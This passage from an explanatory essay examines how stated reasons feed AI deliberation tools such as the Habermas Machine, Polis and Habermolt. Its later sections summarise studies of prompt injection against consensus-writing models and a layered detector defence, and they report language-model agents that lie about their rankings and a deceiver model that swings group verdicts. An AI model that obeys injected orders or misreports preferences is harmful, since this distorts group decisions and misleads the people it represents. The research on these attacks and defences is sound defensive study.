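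Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants did have reasons. They repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. Fifteen of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer asked about the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt under pressure or assumed they must answer as if no harm could occur. In a further study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues took account of each student's moral standards and beliefs about harm, and estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

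McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, acknowledge that Haidt's study had only 30 participants, but argue that Royzman and colleagues' criteria wrongly excluded many people who really were dumbfounded. They gave several moral stories to participants in China, India and a third group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Depending on the story and the group, between 9% and 38% said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than Haidt's figures suggested. However, people who can't think of a reason when asked may still have one.

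The most worrying result for a filter is that students withdrew reasons they still believed because the interviewer seemed to have ruled them out. If the town's officials announce that religious reasons don't count, some honest believers may leave religion off the form because they think it is no longer relevant. The officials would then get the wrong answer even though these believers were neither lying nor mistaken about themselves.

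### When people do know

The best evidence that people know their own reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and Morris and colleagues compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

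The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 means a perfect match. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people only lowered the correlations to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of three common shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

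Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. They may have guessed so low partly because earlier studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of the study's participants did that, so the older method could make accurate people look mistaken.

Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's explanation directly by showing each participant's choices to an observer and paying the observer to work out the weights. If people only applied common ideas about what matters in a home, observers should have done as well as the people who made the choices. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, though people may also have drawn on memories that observers lacked.

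Self-knowledge looked weaker in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. If participants had chosen by the weights they reported, they would have made a different choice in 464 of 2,828 cases (16%). Their importance ratings for each attribute correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at only 0.39 on average. This correlation was calculated across people for each attribute, while Morris and colleagues compared each person's answers about different attributes, so the two results are not directly comparable.

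The optimistic and pessimistic results can be reconciled. People seem to know fairly well how much they cared about the things they were considering, but much less about influences they weren't looking for. People choosing a home were deliberately comparing the attributes in front of them, whereas nobody choosing stockings was thinking about position. A justification filter often has to detect influences that people weren't looking for, such as Vera's upbringing or contempt that a person would be ashamed to notice. The students who changed their hiring criteria to suit the male applicant may have been unaware of such an influence.

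Morris and colleagues also warn that the choices in their study were artificial and had low stakes, and that people may prefer not to know about their own social biases. They had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which few voters do. Participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate, so the officials can't solve the problem by trusting residents who say they know themselves well.

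### Fines for honest mistakes

Sam and Vera may write the same sentence about tired shop workers, and officials couldn't tell from it that he is lying and she is honestly mistaken. In the face experiment, detail, feeling and confidence, which officials might look for in longer statements, did not distinguish invented reasons from reasons for real choices. The participants weren't trying to deceive anyone, so liars might still be detectable, but even a perfect lie detector would pass Vera as well as Ruth.

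Suppose 10 of the 25 believers are lying, the other 15 are like Vera, and an investigation correctly finds that all 25 have doctrinal motives. If the officials fine everyone who gave a false reason, 15 of the 25 people they fine will have told the truth as they understood it. The threat of a fine might also frighten Ruth into giving no reason, since she can't be certain that an investigator would agree with her about her motives.

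The officials could fine only people who knew the reason they gave was false. They would then have to establish both Sam's actual motive and what he believed it was, and he could claim to be as surprised by the findings as Vera. Or they could abolish the fines and correct the count whenever an investigation reveals a different motive. That would be fairer to Vera, but it would give Sam little reason to be honest, so the officials would need to investigate many more people.

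A method that pays people for honesty, like the truth serum, would not change Vera's answer either, because she already reports what she believes about herself.

### Coming to believe the rewarded reason

Someone who lies about their reasons may come to believe the lie. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that after explaining why they "chose" an option they had rejected, people can come to like it more. Hall and colleagues suggest that participants who defend the opposite of an opinion they had given are using their own arguments on themselves, which may persuade them more effectively than another person could.

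Older experiments indicate when this is likely to happen. Nisbett and Wilson describe research by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views. Students who believed they had chosen to write the essay moved towards its position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they wrongly recalled already holding their new opinion. In such experiments, people who are forced or paid a lot to write do not change their views.

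If the same is true of stated reasons, people who misreport for a large reward may know they are lying, while those who do it for a small one may believe what they wrote. Sam badly wants the ban, so he has an obvious explanation for why he wrote about shop workers. A neighbour who cares only a little about the ban, and felt free to write anything, has no such explanation and may conclude that the workers were the reason. This is an extrapolation, because the essay experiments measured people's opinions on an issue, not their beliefs about their own motives.

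Self-persuasion also weakens the restraint that comes from a dislike of lying. When 20 of the 25 believers refused to lie, the count was tied and the ban failed. If just one of those 20 sincerely came to believe that concern for the workers was their reason, the ban would pass 41 to 40. No one's preferences would have changed, and the officials would have no additional lie to find.

Sam might also come to care about shop workers, as deliberative democrats hope, and the officials would then be right to count his new reason. But he could come to believe that he cares while still wanting the ban only because of his doctrine. If the town then gave the workers a weekday off instead of passing the ban, he would find that he still wanted the shops closed on Sundays, and would probably think of another reason.

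## How AI deliberation tools use written reasons

Officials who read Sam's and Vera's forms have to decide whether the reasons on them are acceptable. An *AI mediator* is a language-model system that turns participants' written opinions into a *group statement*, a text offered as their common position. It treats what Sam wrote as evidence of what he would agree to, without deciding whether his reason is acceptable. His reason can still change the group statement.

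### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, who spent roughly 15 minutes on each question. One question was whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has six steps:

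1. Each person has five minutes to write a private paragraph of 10 to 200 words. Most people state a position and justify it.
2. A *generative model*, a language model trained to write group statements, drafts many candidates from these paragraphs.
3. A second language model, the *personalized reward model*, predicts how each person would rank the drafts, using that person's paragraph.
4. A voting rule called the *Schulze method* combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
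5. The participants see several drafts that won such simulated elections and rank them. The Schulze method picks the group's choice from these real rankings.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the chosen statement. The system repeats the drafting and selection with the critiques added, the participants rank the new statements, and they finally say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

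The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, larger majorities override smaller ones. In a group of nine, for example, draft A might beat B by 6 to 3, B might beat C by 7 to 2, and C might beat A by 5 to 4. The method overrides the 5–4 result, and A wins. DeepMind's researchers wanted a rule that keeps very similar drafts from splitting the vote, because a language model often produces near-copies.

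### A paragraph that serves as a ballot

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. In its simulated elections, each participant's written paragraph is in effect their ballot. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that each simulated election has 16 drafts, and that the participants later rank the winners of four such elections. They therefore see only four of the 64 drafts. Their rankings can correct a bad prediction about those four, but can't bring back any of the other 60.

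Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that when the researchers tested the system with parts removed, the simulated election was the part most responsible for statements that people strongly endorsed.

Suppose Sam is in a group of five discussing Sunday trading, and the reward model predicts that the other four will split evenly between the two leading drafts. One draft would close every shop because the town has always shared a day of rest. The other would close only shops with employees, so that staff get a day off. Sam will ask for Sunday closing, but the reason he gives could decide which draft wins. If he writes that Sunday is holy, the model will probably predict that he prefers the first draft, which would then win 3 to 2. If he writes about tired shop workers instead, it will probably predict that he prefers the second,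 which would win by the same margin.

Here every predicted ranking has equal weight, and Sam's reason affects what his ranking is. A strict justification filter would instead reduce the weight of his ballot if it rejected his reason. His reason can also matter before the election, if the generative model puts his argument into a draft, and after it, if the argument convinces other participants when they rank the finalists.

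A false reason can therefore hurt Sam. If he gives Ruth's reason instead of his own, he may get the draft that lets shops without employees stay open. The earlier proof about two people who want the same thing doesn't quite apply here, because Ruth and Sam may want different group statements even though both want a ban. But if the town will look only at whether the statement supports a ban, the wrong details won't hurt Sam.

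Chooi and colleagues criticise a different part of the design, the Schulze method. They argue that it is a poor way to find common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They would require the winner to be in the *proportional veto core*. This lets a group with 40% of the participants block a draft if all its members prefer the same other drafts to it, and those drafts make up more than 60% of the total. With 16 drafts, two people in a group of five could block one by both ranking the same ten above it.

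Their example has 99 neutral drafts that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, the Schulze method selects it, because 99 interchangeable drafts carry no more weight than one. The proportional veto core would let the minority block it. In the simulated election, though, the system would still have to infer from people's paragraphs whom the draft offends.

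### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, a member of each group received training as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers accounted for length.

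In three larger sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people. These participants ranked revised statements higher when the system had used their critiques than when it had ignored them.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who read each other's opinions without a mediator.

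Critiques gave dissenters extra influence. In groups that disagreed at the start, the minority averaged 29% of members. In an analysis of the texts, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. However, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

DeepMind also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. It met for three weekly sessions in April and May 2023. After the discussions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

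These experiments are good evidence that people will endorse statements based on their written opinions, but weak evidence about strategic misreporting, because no decision depended on the statements and participants had little reason to lie. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that users must be prepared to contribute in good faith. The 2026 paper says that the system assumes people are sincere and calls for research on what happens when they aren't. Having people's preferences represented as rankings limits exaggeration, because a ranking records only the order of the drafts. An earlier version of the system added up estimates of how strongly people liked each draft, which could reward someone for overstating their feelings.

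The private format removes the restraint that Elster saw in public argument, since Omar never reads Sam's paragraph and can't hold him to it. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects more generally that the design confines people to writing and rating opinions alone. But privacy may also make people more honest, since Sam can admit an unpopular motive without his neighbours seeing it.

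### Polis and other designs

Other tools ask people for different things, and these affect how much a written reason can do.

| Tool | What people provide | What the tool does with their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | A paragraph, rankings and a critique | Uses them to draft statements and predict votes |
| Polis | Short statements, and votes on other people's | Counts votes on a reason if someone submits it as a statement |
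| Generative social choice | Survey answers and ratings with explanations | Summarizes them to draft statements, and uses them to predict ratings |
| Moral graph | An interview, and comparisons between values | Turns them into values for participants to compare |
| Habermolt | An interview with an AI agent | Stores them so that the agent can write and vote for the person |

Polis is an online platform where people submit short statements about a policy question and vote on statements by others. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements with high approval in every group. If there were two equally large groups, a statement accepted by 60% of each would do better than one accepted by 95% of one group and 35% of the other, even though the second has more supporters overall.

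If someone submits "Shop workers need a guaranteed day off", Polis counts the votes on that statement separately from the votes on a Sunday ban. The town can then see how many supporters of the ban accept the argument, but not how many want the ban because of it. Sam could honestly agree that shop workers need a day off but support the ban for another reason.

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) report that Polis limits how much each user can contribute and has no direct replies. They present such limits as ways to stop a few people from dominating and to prevent hostile exchanges. The limits don't make it harder for users to vote for a reason they don't hold.

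### Statements for several groups

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) produce a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion, instead of seeking a single common position. In an August 2024 survey, they asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion in their own words, rate five example statements and explain each rating.

The language model GPT-4o then predicted how each person would rate a new statement, using that person's answers, ratings and explanations. It also used summaries of people's answers to draft statements for groups with similar views. To choose five statements for 100 people, the procedure looks for a statement that 20 of them would rate highly, assigns those 20 people to it, and repeats the search among the rest.

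Fish and colleagues prove that this satisfies a condition called *balanced justified representation*, provided the model does both tasks perfectly. If at least 20 of the 100 people would rate some statement at 5 or more, at least one of them must be matched with a statement on the list that they would also rate at 5 or more. The same holds for every other rating level and for any statement that anyone could write.

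In practice, the predictions were wrong by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. A new sample of 100 people then rated the finished list, and the researchers matched each person with one statement. Of these people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements itself, the figure was 78, so the more elaborate procedure made only a modest difference.

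Fish and colleagues say their method needs better protection against malicious input before anyone uses it for important decisions. They suggest letting participants vote on the list alongside statements written by other participants, and adopting the list only if the votes show that it represents every sufficiently large group. This check would use real votes, but participants can also misreport their views when they vote.

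Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method in a second paper, *Generative Social Choice*. Their system, PROSE, can use any text about each person and keeps the whole list of statements within a word limit. They also show how the guarantee weakens when the language model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be off by one level and the model's drafts win only 80% of the support that the best possible drafts would, a group that would otherwise need 20 members for protection needs 25. The guarantee also applies only if the members' assigned statements fall more than two levels short of the rating they could all have had.

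This allowance works for small misreadings, but a lie can make a prediction wrong by almost the whole scale, and the guarantee then provides no protection. In tests on drug reviews and comments about a city, PROSE scored higher than four simpler methods. A language model supplied the ratings, so the tests don't show whether the people who wrote the comments would have been satisfied.

### The moral graph

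In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI systems. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the programme. One result was the *moral graph*, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted to collect people's values in a form that developers could use to train a language model.

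A chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should respond in a difficult case, such as when a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks for advice. If the participant answers with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asks for the reasons behind it. It then describes the participant's value, meaning what they think is worth paying attention to in such a choice, and the participant can correct the description. Other participants read about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether that person has become wiser. Each yes strengthens an arrow from the first value to the second, and the values these judgments favour rank highest.

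Klingefjord and colleagues tried their process with 500 Americans, and 89% felt that it represented them well. They also aim for robustness, meaning that a well-resourced group should find it hard to steer the result.

The moral graph comes closest to a justification filter, because a participant's original demand has no influence until the chatbot finds a value behind it. The group then judges that value. If Sam gave Ruth's reason, other people might well agree that caring about exhausted workers is wise, but their answers wouldn't show whether Sam cares about those workers.

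### AI agents that deliberate for people

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file called its memory. When it joins a discussion, it uses the memory to write an opinion and rank the candidate statements. It can also add its own statement if it finds an important position missing. The website uses the Schulze method to pick the winner and recalculates the result whenever someone's contribution changes.

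A reason that a user mentions once can therefore affect many later discussions, including some that the user never hears about. The agent may also lose the reason. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity score 0.745) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Low and colleagues think the language model's tendencies may be replacing what the agent knows about its user, though they haven't isolated the cause.

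Users can correct an agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, but only 8 of the 91 people with agents on the site had ever revised an opinion. Someone like Ruth could be honest in her interview and still have a reason on record that isn't hers.

Low and colleagues worried that agents that both write and rank statements might write to win, at the expense of representing their users. They compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten discussions, and two language models judged the website's method the most representative. This result offers some reassurance about the agents, but it doesn't address users who mislead their own agents. The judges also relied on what the agents had recorded about each user.

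### Use in real decisions

As of late 2026, Polis has the strongest record of use in real policymaking. Boehmer and colleagues note that governments have used it for national policy in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere. In 2015, a public consultation in Taiwan used Polis to look for agreement on how to regulate Uber, and the government later adopted rules that reflected several points participants had agreed on. Residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, have used it to suggest improvements to their city. The United Nations has used Remesh, a similar platform, in peacebuilding.

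The published evidence on the newer tools comes mainly from research studies. DeepMind's citizens' assembly was an experiment, and Fish and colleagues' abortion statements came from a survey. Habermolt is open to the public, but by May 2026 it had only 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI to support deliberation on a large scale, say the components needed for this can work in carefully designed settings but don't yet work reliably everywhere.

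Polis has had the most influence on policy of these tools, but private justifications have the least direct effect on its results because people vote on the statements themselves. Researchers have mostly tested the tools that convert a person's written paragraph into a vote on people who had little to gain by lying.

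## How participants can game AI deliberation tools

People who do have something to gain could game these tools in two ways. They could use *prompt injection*, which means including instructions to the language model in the opinion they submit, such as telling it to disregard everyone else. Or they could write an ordinary-looking opinion that exaggerates their views or gives reasons they don't hold. A human reader would usually notice a prompt injection, but an insincere opinion can match an honest person's word for word. Researchers have tested prompt injection on real opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, but they have paid much less attention to insincere opinions. A small example shows how insincere opinions could work.

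### Asking for more than one wants

Nora, who works in a shop, would like the shops to close at noon on Sundays. She is in a group with Sam, Ruth, Petra and Omar, and an AI mediator like the Habermas Machine has written three drafts. One would close the shops all day, one would close them at noon, and one would leave the hours alone. If everyone writes honestly, the system predicts these rankings:

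| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | All day | Noon | No change |
| Ruth | All day | Noon | No change |
| Nora | Noon | All day | No change |
| Petra | Noon | No change | All day |
| Omar | No change | Noon | All day |

The noon draft beats the all-day draft by 3 to 2 and no change by 4 to 1, so it wins.

But Nora expects the town council to meet any request halfway. If the group asks for noon, the shops will probably close at about four, and if it asks for the whole day, probably at noon. So she writes that Sunday shifts have ruined her health and that half a day off is no rest at all. The system now predicts that she would rank the all-day draft first and the noon draft second. The all-day draft beats each of the others by 3 to 2 and becomes the group statement.

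Her paragraph contains no instructions to the model, and the system cannot check her claims about her health. But she is taking a risk, because if the council adopts the statement as written, the shops will close all day, which she likes less than closing at noon.

Sam has fewer options. He wants the all-day draft to win, but the system already predicts that he would rank it first, so exaggerating his support can't help. He could only pretend to hate the noon draft so that the system ranks it last for him, and it would still beat both of the others. In a group of five, if one draft beats every other on honest rankings, someone who prefers a different draft can at best force a tie by lying. At least three of the other four people prefer the leading draft to the liar's favourite. The Schulze method would override that majority only for larger ones, so at least four people would have to rank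 some draft above the leading one. At least three of them would be doing so honestly, which means the leading draft would not have beaten every other one on honest rankings. Two people who lie together can overcome this limit if there are four or more drafts.

Lying can be worth more in larger groups. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures manipulation by how many honest copies of themselves voters would need before they no longer wanted to lie. Under the Borda count, a few honest copies can be worth more than a lie. Rules that always elect any option that beats every other one head-to-head, such as the Schulze method, can do much worse on this measure in large electorates.

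### Opinions that give the model orders

Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested what happens when one participant addresses the model directly. Some academics have already tried this by hiding messages in their papers to sway AI reviewers. In the version revised in February 2026, the researchers took 62 yes-or-no policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments, along with the three to six opinions that participants had written on each, and made copies in which an attack replaced one opinion. Some attacks gave the model direct orders, others insisted that the group could never agree, and the rest used emotional appeals, false claims of expert support or invented statistics.

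Three small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) wrote a consensus statement from each original set of opinions and from each altered set. A classifier labelled every statement as for the policy, against it or ambiguous. Gudiño and colleagues measured how often the label stayed the same after an attack. They also gave each group a score by averaging its members' positions, with a supporter counted as 1, an opponent as −1 and an unsure person as 0. For example, a group with one supporter, three opponents and one unsure person scores −0.4.

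All three models were vulnerable, most of all when the group's score was near zero. Attacks worked best when they favoured the side the group leaned against. Orders, and claims that agreement was impossible, changed more statements than emotional appeals, false authority or invented statistics did. An exaggerating participant might use those last three methods too, but most of the texts in the study also contained instructions on what the model's statement should say, so the comparison doesn't show what exaggeration would do alone.

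*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a larger version of the study with seven models. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into agreement and changed 58% of opposing ones. Attacks against a policy were weaker, turning 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of favourable ones into disagreement. In nearly all the models, attacks also worked better when they pushed towards the positions of right-wing unionist parties than towards those of left-wing parties that favour independence for parts of the United Kingdom. The same attack may therefore help one side of a debate more than the other.

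### A defence that mostly teaches the model to count

The researchers' defence has three layers. First, a second language model reads each contribution and deletes it if it looks like an attack. This detector flagged 99.31% of the attacks and none of the genuine opinions. Next, the system replaces each remaining opinion with a structured summary, which consists of a label (for, against or unsure) and a short list of the person's reasons. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model that writes the statement. They rewarded it for listing each participant's position and working out the majority before it wrote anything. Gudiño-Rosero gives these results for Llama 3.1 8B under attack:

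| Defence | Statements with the wrong label |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured summaries | 41.6% |
| Detector, summaries and fine-tuning | 20.2% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in errors. With more than 99% of the attacks deleted, the model still gave the wrong answer almost half the time, so much of the error must have come from its being bad at identifying the majority position. It had this weakness before anyone attacked it. In the earlier study, 63% of Llama's ordinary statements and 56% of the Habermas Machine's did not match the group's score. That measure may be unfair to a mediator, because there can be good reason for a statement meant to find common ground not to favor a narrow majority. But giving the model a calculator instead of fine-tuning it also lowered the error rate, to 29.6%, so counting does seem to have been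 the main problem.

The defence remained weaker for evenly split groups. In the February version, the defended model still turned a fair number of ambiguous statements into clear agreement or disagreement. In the later version, more than 75% of ambiguous statements kept their label under attack. Even when nobody attacked, the defence changed the label of about 15% of statements.

A model that counts positions can also reward exaggeration. Suppose two people support a policy, two oppose it and Nora is unsure. The group's score is zero, so the statement should be ambiguous. If Nora claims to be firmly in favour, the score rises to 0.2 and the statement should support the policy. Exaggerating gives her the most influence in closely divided groups like this one, where the models were already least reliable.

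These error rates may not carry over to other systems. The models were small, and they wrote each statement directly, without a simulated election, critiques or a vote by the participants. The full Habermas Machine might resist such attacks better. But the attacks were fairly crude, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that people can study any published detector and learn to write text that evades it.

### False reasons without any orders

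The detector has no evident way to spot Nora's exaggeration. Its written policy is to accept "Factual or non-factual reasoning without attempt to override LLM's task", and a fair system would almost have to, because honest people also argue badly and get facts wrong. Under the policy, participants should give their own reasoning and not mislead anyone, but the detector has only the text to go on, and nothing in Nora's text shows that she would be content with a half-day. Gudiño and colleagues did not test insincere reasons.

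Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, acknowledged this gap in January 2026 when they called for research on insincere participants. They thought some people might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. They recommended red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system. They also suggested methods for detecting insincere opinions, procedures that encourage honesty, and a way of combining rankings that accounts for strategic participants.

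Each remedy has problems that the town's officials have already faced. Detecting misreporting would require evidence about Nora beyond her paragraph. Payments for honest text would have to be worth more to her than getting the closing time she wants. A system designed to correct for exaggeration might discount strong language, including that of Ruth, who may really believe that half a day off is no rest. *Social Choice with Text* (2026), a position paper, presents the use of text-processing algorithms in collective decisions as a new research agenda, so designers have little theory to use yet.

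No published experiment seems to have given people a real stake in the outcome and let them mislead an AI mediator. The nearest evidence comes from groups made up only of language models. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each model in a group saw part of a story, and the group had to work out what had happened. When all the models were honest, a majority voted for the truth in 72.5% of 360 runs. When one was a deceiver, that fell to 14.17% of another 360 runs, even with the deceiver's own vote excluded. Most of the drop appeared as soon as the models read each other's testimony.

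In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one model made a final decision after reading other models' views. It was less accurate when more advisers were misleading, and when those advisers were more capable or wrote longer arguments. Both experiments used questions with correct answers. The group statement on Sunday trading has no correct answer, but opinions often contain factual claims. If Nora writes that half the town's shop staff are about to resign, the mediator may repeat the claim in a draft, where her neighbours will read it in the mediator's neutral prose.

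*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes the same danger in web search. A misleading page affects only its own entry in an ordinary list of results, but it can distort the whole answer when the results are combined into a summary. The paper proposes scoring each source by how informatively it agrees with the others and removing low-scoring ones before the model writes its summary. This makes sense for facts that several sources can confirm. If the method were used on opinions, it could remove a sincere person whose reasons nobody else shares and keep 25 believers who have all agreed to write about tired shop workers.

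### Language models as strategic voters

Nora had to work out for herself that exaggeration would help, but a language model could do this for her, or an AI agent could do it while voting on her behalf. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how well models can find a false ballot that would get them a better result. It contains 600 elections under five voting rules, and such a ballot exists in half of them. The model receives its true preferences and everybody else's ballots. Each election has five voters and three to five options, few enough for a program to try every possible ballot and find the best one.

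The June 2026 paper reports baselines for judging language models but no results for the models themselves. In elections where a profitable lie exists, a voter who is always honest never finds one, a voter who picks a valid ballot at random finds one 22.01% of the time, and exhaustive search always finds one. A good strategist also has to recognize when lying can't help. The random voter submits a false ballot in about 93% of those elections.

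Other experiments suggest that current models have at least some of the necessary skills. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), three models named the correct winner in all 1,500 trials when told which rule to apply. A voter who can do that can compare the results of different ballots. *PoliticalSim* (2026) simulated elections in which models voted twice and knew the first result before voting again. In single-seat districts, when two of the models changed their votes, they nearly always did so strategically, switching from a candidate with no chance to the best one who had a chance. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to follow whoever was already popular.

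Language models have also gained by misreporting. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted, and a fixed procedure matched them. Agents that lied about their rankings got better matches under the Boston mechanism, which favours people who put an option first. Lying often backfired under EADA, a more complicated procedure, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those agents had misunderstood the rules or tried to be too clever. The agents in the study knew everyone's preferences, which a participant in a private deliberation would not know.

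To game an AI mediator, a model would have to find a paragraph that leads to the right predicted ranking. This is harder than filling in a ballot, but the model could practise. The questions and data from the Habermas Machine experiments are public, and Tessler and colleagues note that one could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots. Nora could make a rough copy, invent paragraphs for her four neighbours and ask a chatbot to test 20 versions of her own paragraph. The more she knew about her neighbours, the more useful this would be. Glazer and Rubinstein's questionnaires worked only on people who gave up after a few attempts, and someone with a chatbot to run the tests has little reason to give up.

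### Submissions written by chatbots

There is little direct evidence about people who use chatbots to write persuasive submissions to deliberation tools. The closest evidence comes from Habermolt, where the opinions that agents wrote from memory tended to resemble one another. Low and colleagues found that this similarity was not limited to one model. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, were equally similar to one another (0.747). Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

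If many residents ask chatbots for help, a mediator may therefore find more agreement about reasons than exists. Organised campaigns would also become harder to recognise. Repeated wording reveals when 25 believers have copied the same leaflet, but 25 people who have never met may produce similar wording by asking similar chatbots to improve their paragraphs.

Chatbots can help honest participants too. Tessler and colleagues worry that the Habermas Machine's reward model may misread people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. They suggest an AI coach could ask such people clarifying questions before deliberation starts. This would help Ruth if the system had misunderstood her, but Sam could use the same coach to make his borrowed reason more detailed and convincing.

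Nobody seems to have measured whether having a chatbot write an opinion helps the user get a group statement they prefer. An experimenter could record everyone's true ranking of possible outcomes, pay one member of each group according to the result, and let half of those paid members use a chatbot. Comparing how often paid members got their way with and without a chatbot would give a first estimate of the effect.

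### Which defences would stop Nora

The participants' vote is a good safeguard against prompt injection. If an attack produces a statement that ignores four of the five members, those four can rank it last, provided at least one other finalist is acceptable. The vote is a much weaker safeguard against Nora, because the all-day draft is a reasonable statement that two of her neighbours sincerely prefer. She can put it first again when she ranks the finalists herself, and it then wins by the same 3 to 2.

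People's approval may also be a poor test of how the system treated them. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the Habermas Machine study. They argue that participants may trust the system because they think it is more objective than it is, without understanding choices such as how it ranks the drafts. A group that believes a neutral machine has found its common ground may not examine whose exaggeration shaped the text.

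Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the rankings the system predicts for them, so they can correct mistakes. This would help honest people whose rankings the model predicted wrongly, and it could stop a bad prediction from eliminating a draft before anyone sees it. But it would also show Nora immediately whether her paragraph had worked. The officials could reduce that problem by letting people correct a ranking only once, although this would also limit honest corrections.

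Structured summaries reduce the advantage of dramatic writing. Nora's account of her ruined health might become "Sunday shifts are bad for staff", with a label marking her as a supporter of closing. But the summary can lose detail that mattered to an honest writer, and the model may add claims the writer never made. Summaries also make false reasons harder to recognise. If Sam writes about tired shop workers, his summary may be identical to Ruth's, without any awkward phrasing that might have raised doubts.

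Identity checks can stop one person from posing as several. In a group of five, a second account raises someone's share of the votes from 20% to 40% and lets them tell joint lies that a single member can't. Other participants' wariness is not a reliable substitute for these checks. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds and tried to agree on a description. People were less willing to adopt the wording of partners they thought were AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a larger share of the group. An identity check would keep out the extra accounts, but it would not stop a verified resident from submitting a chatbot's paragraph or a reason they don't hold.

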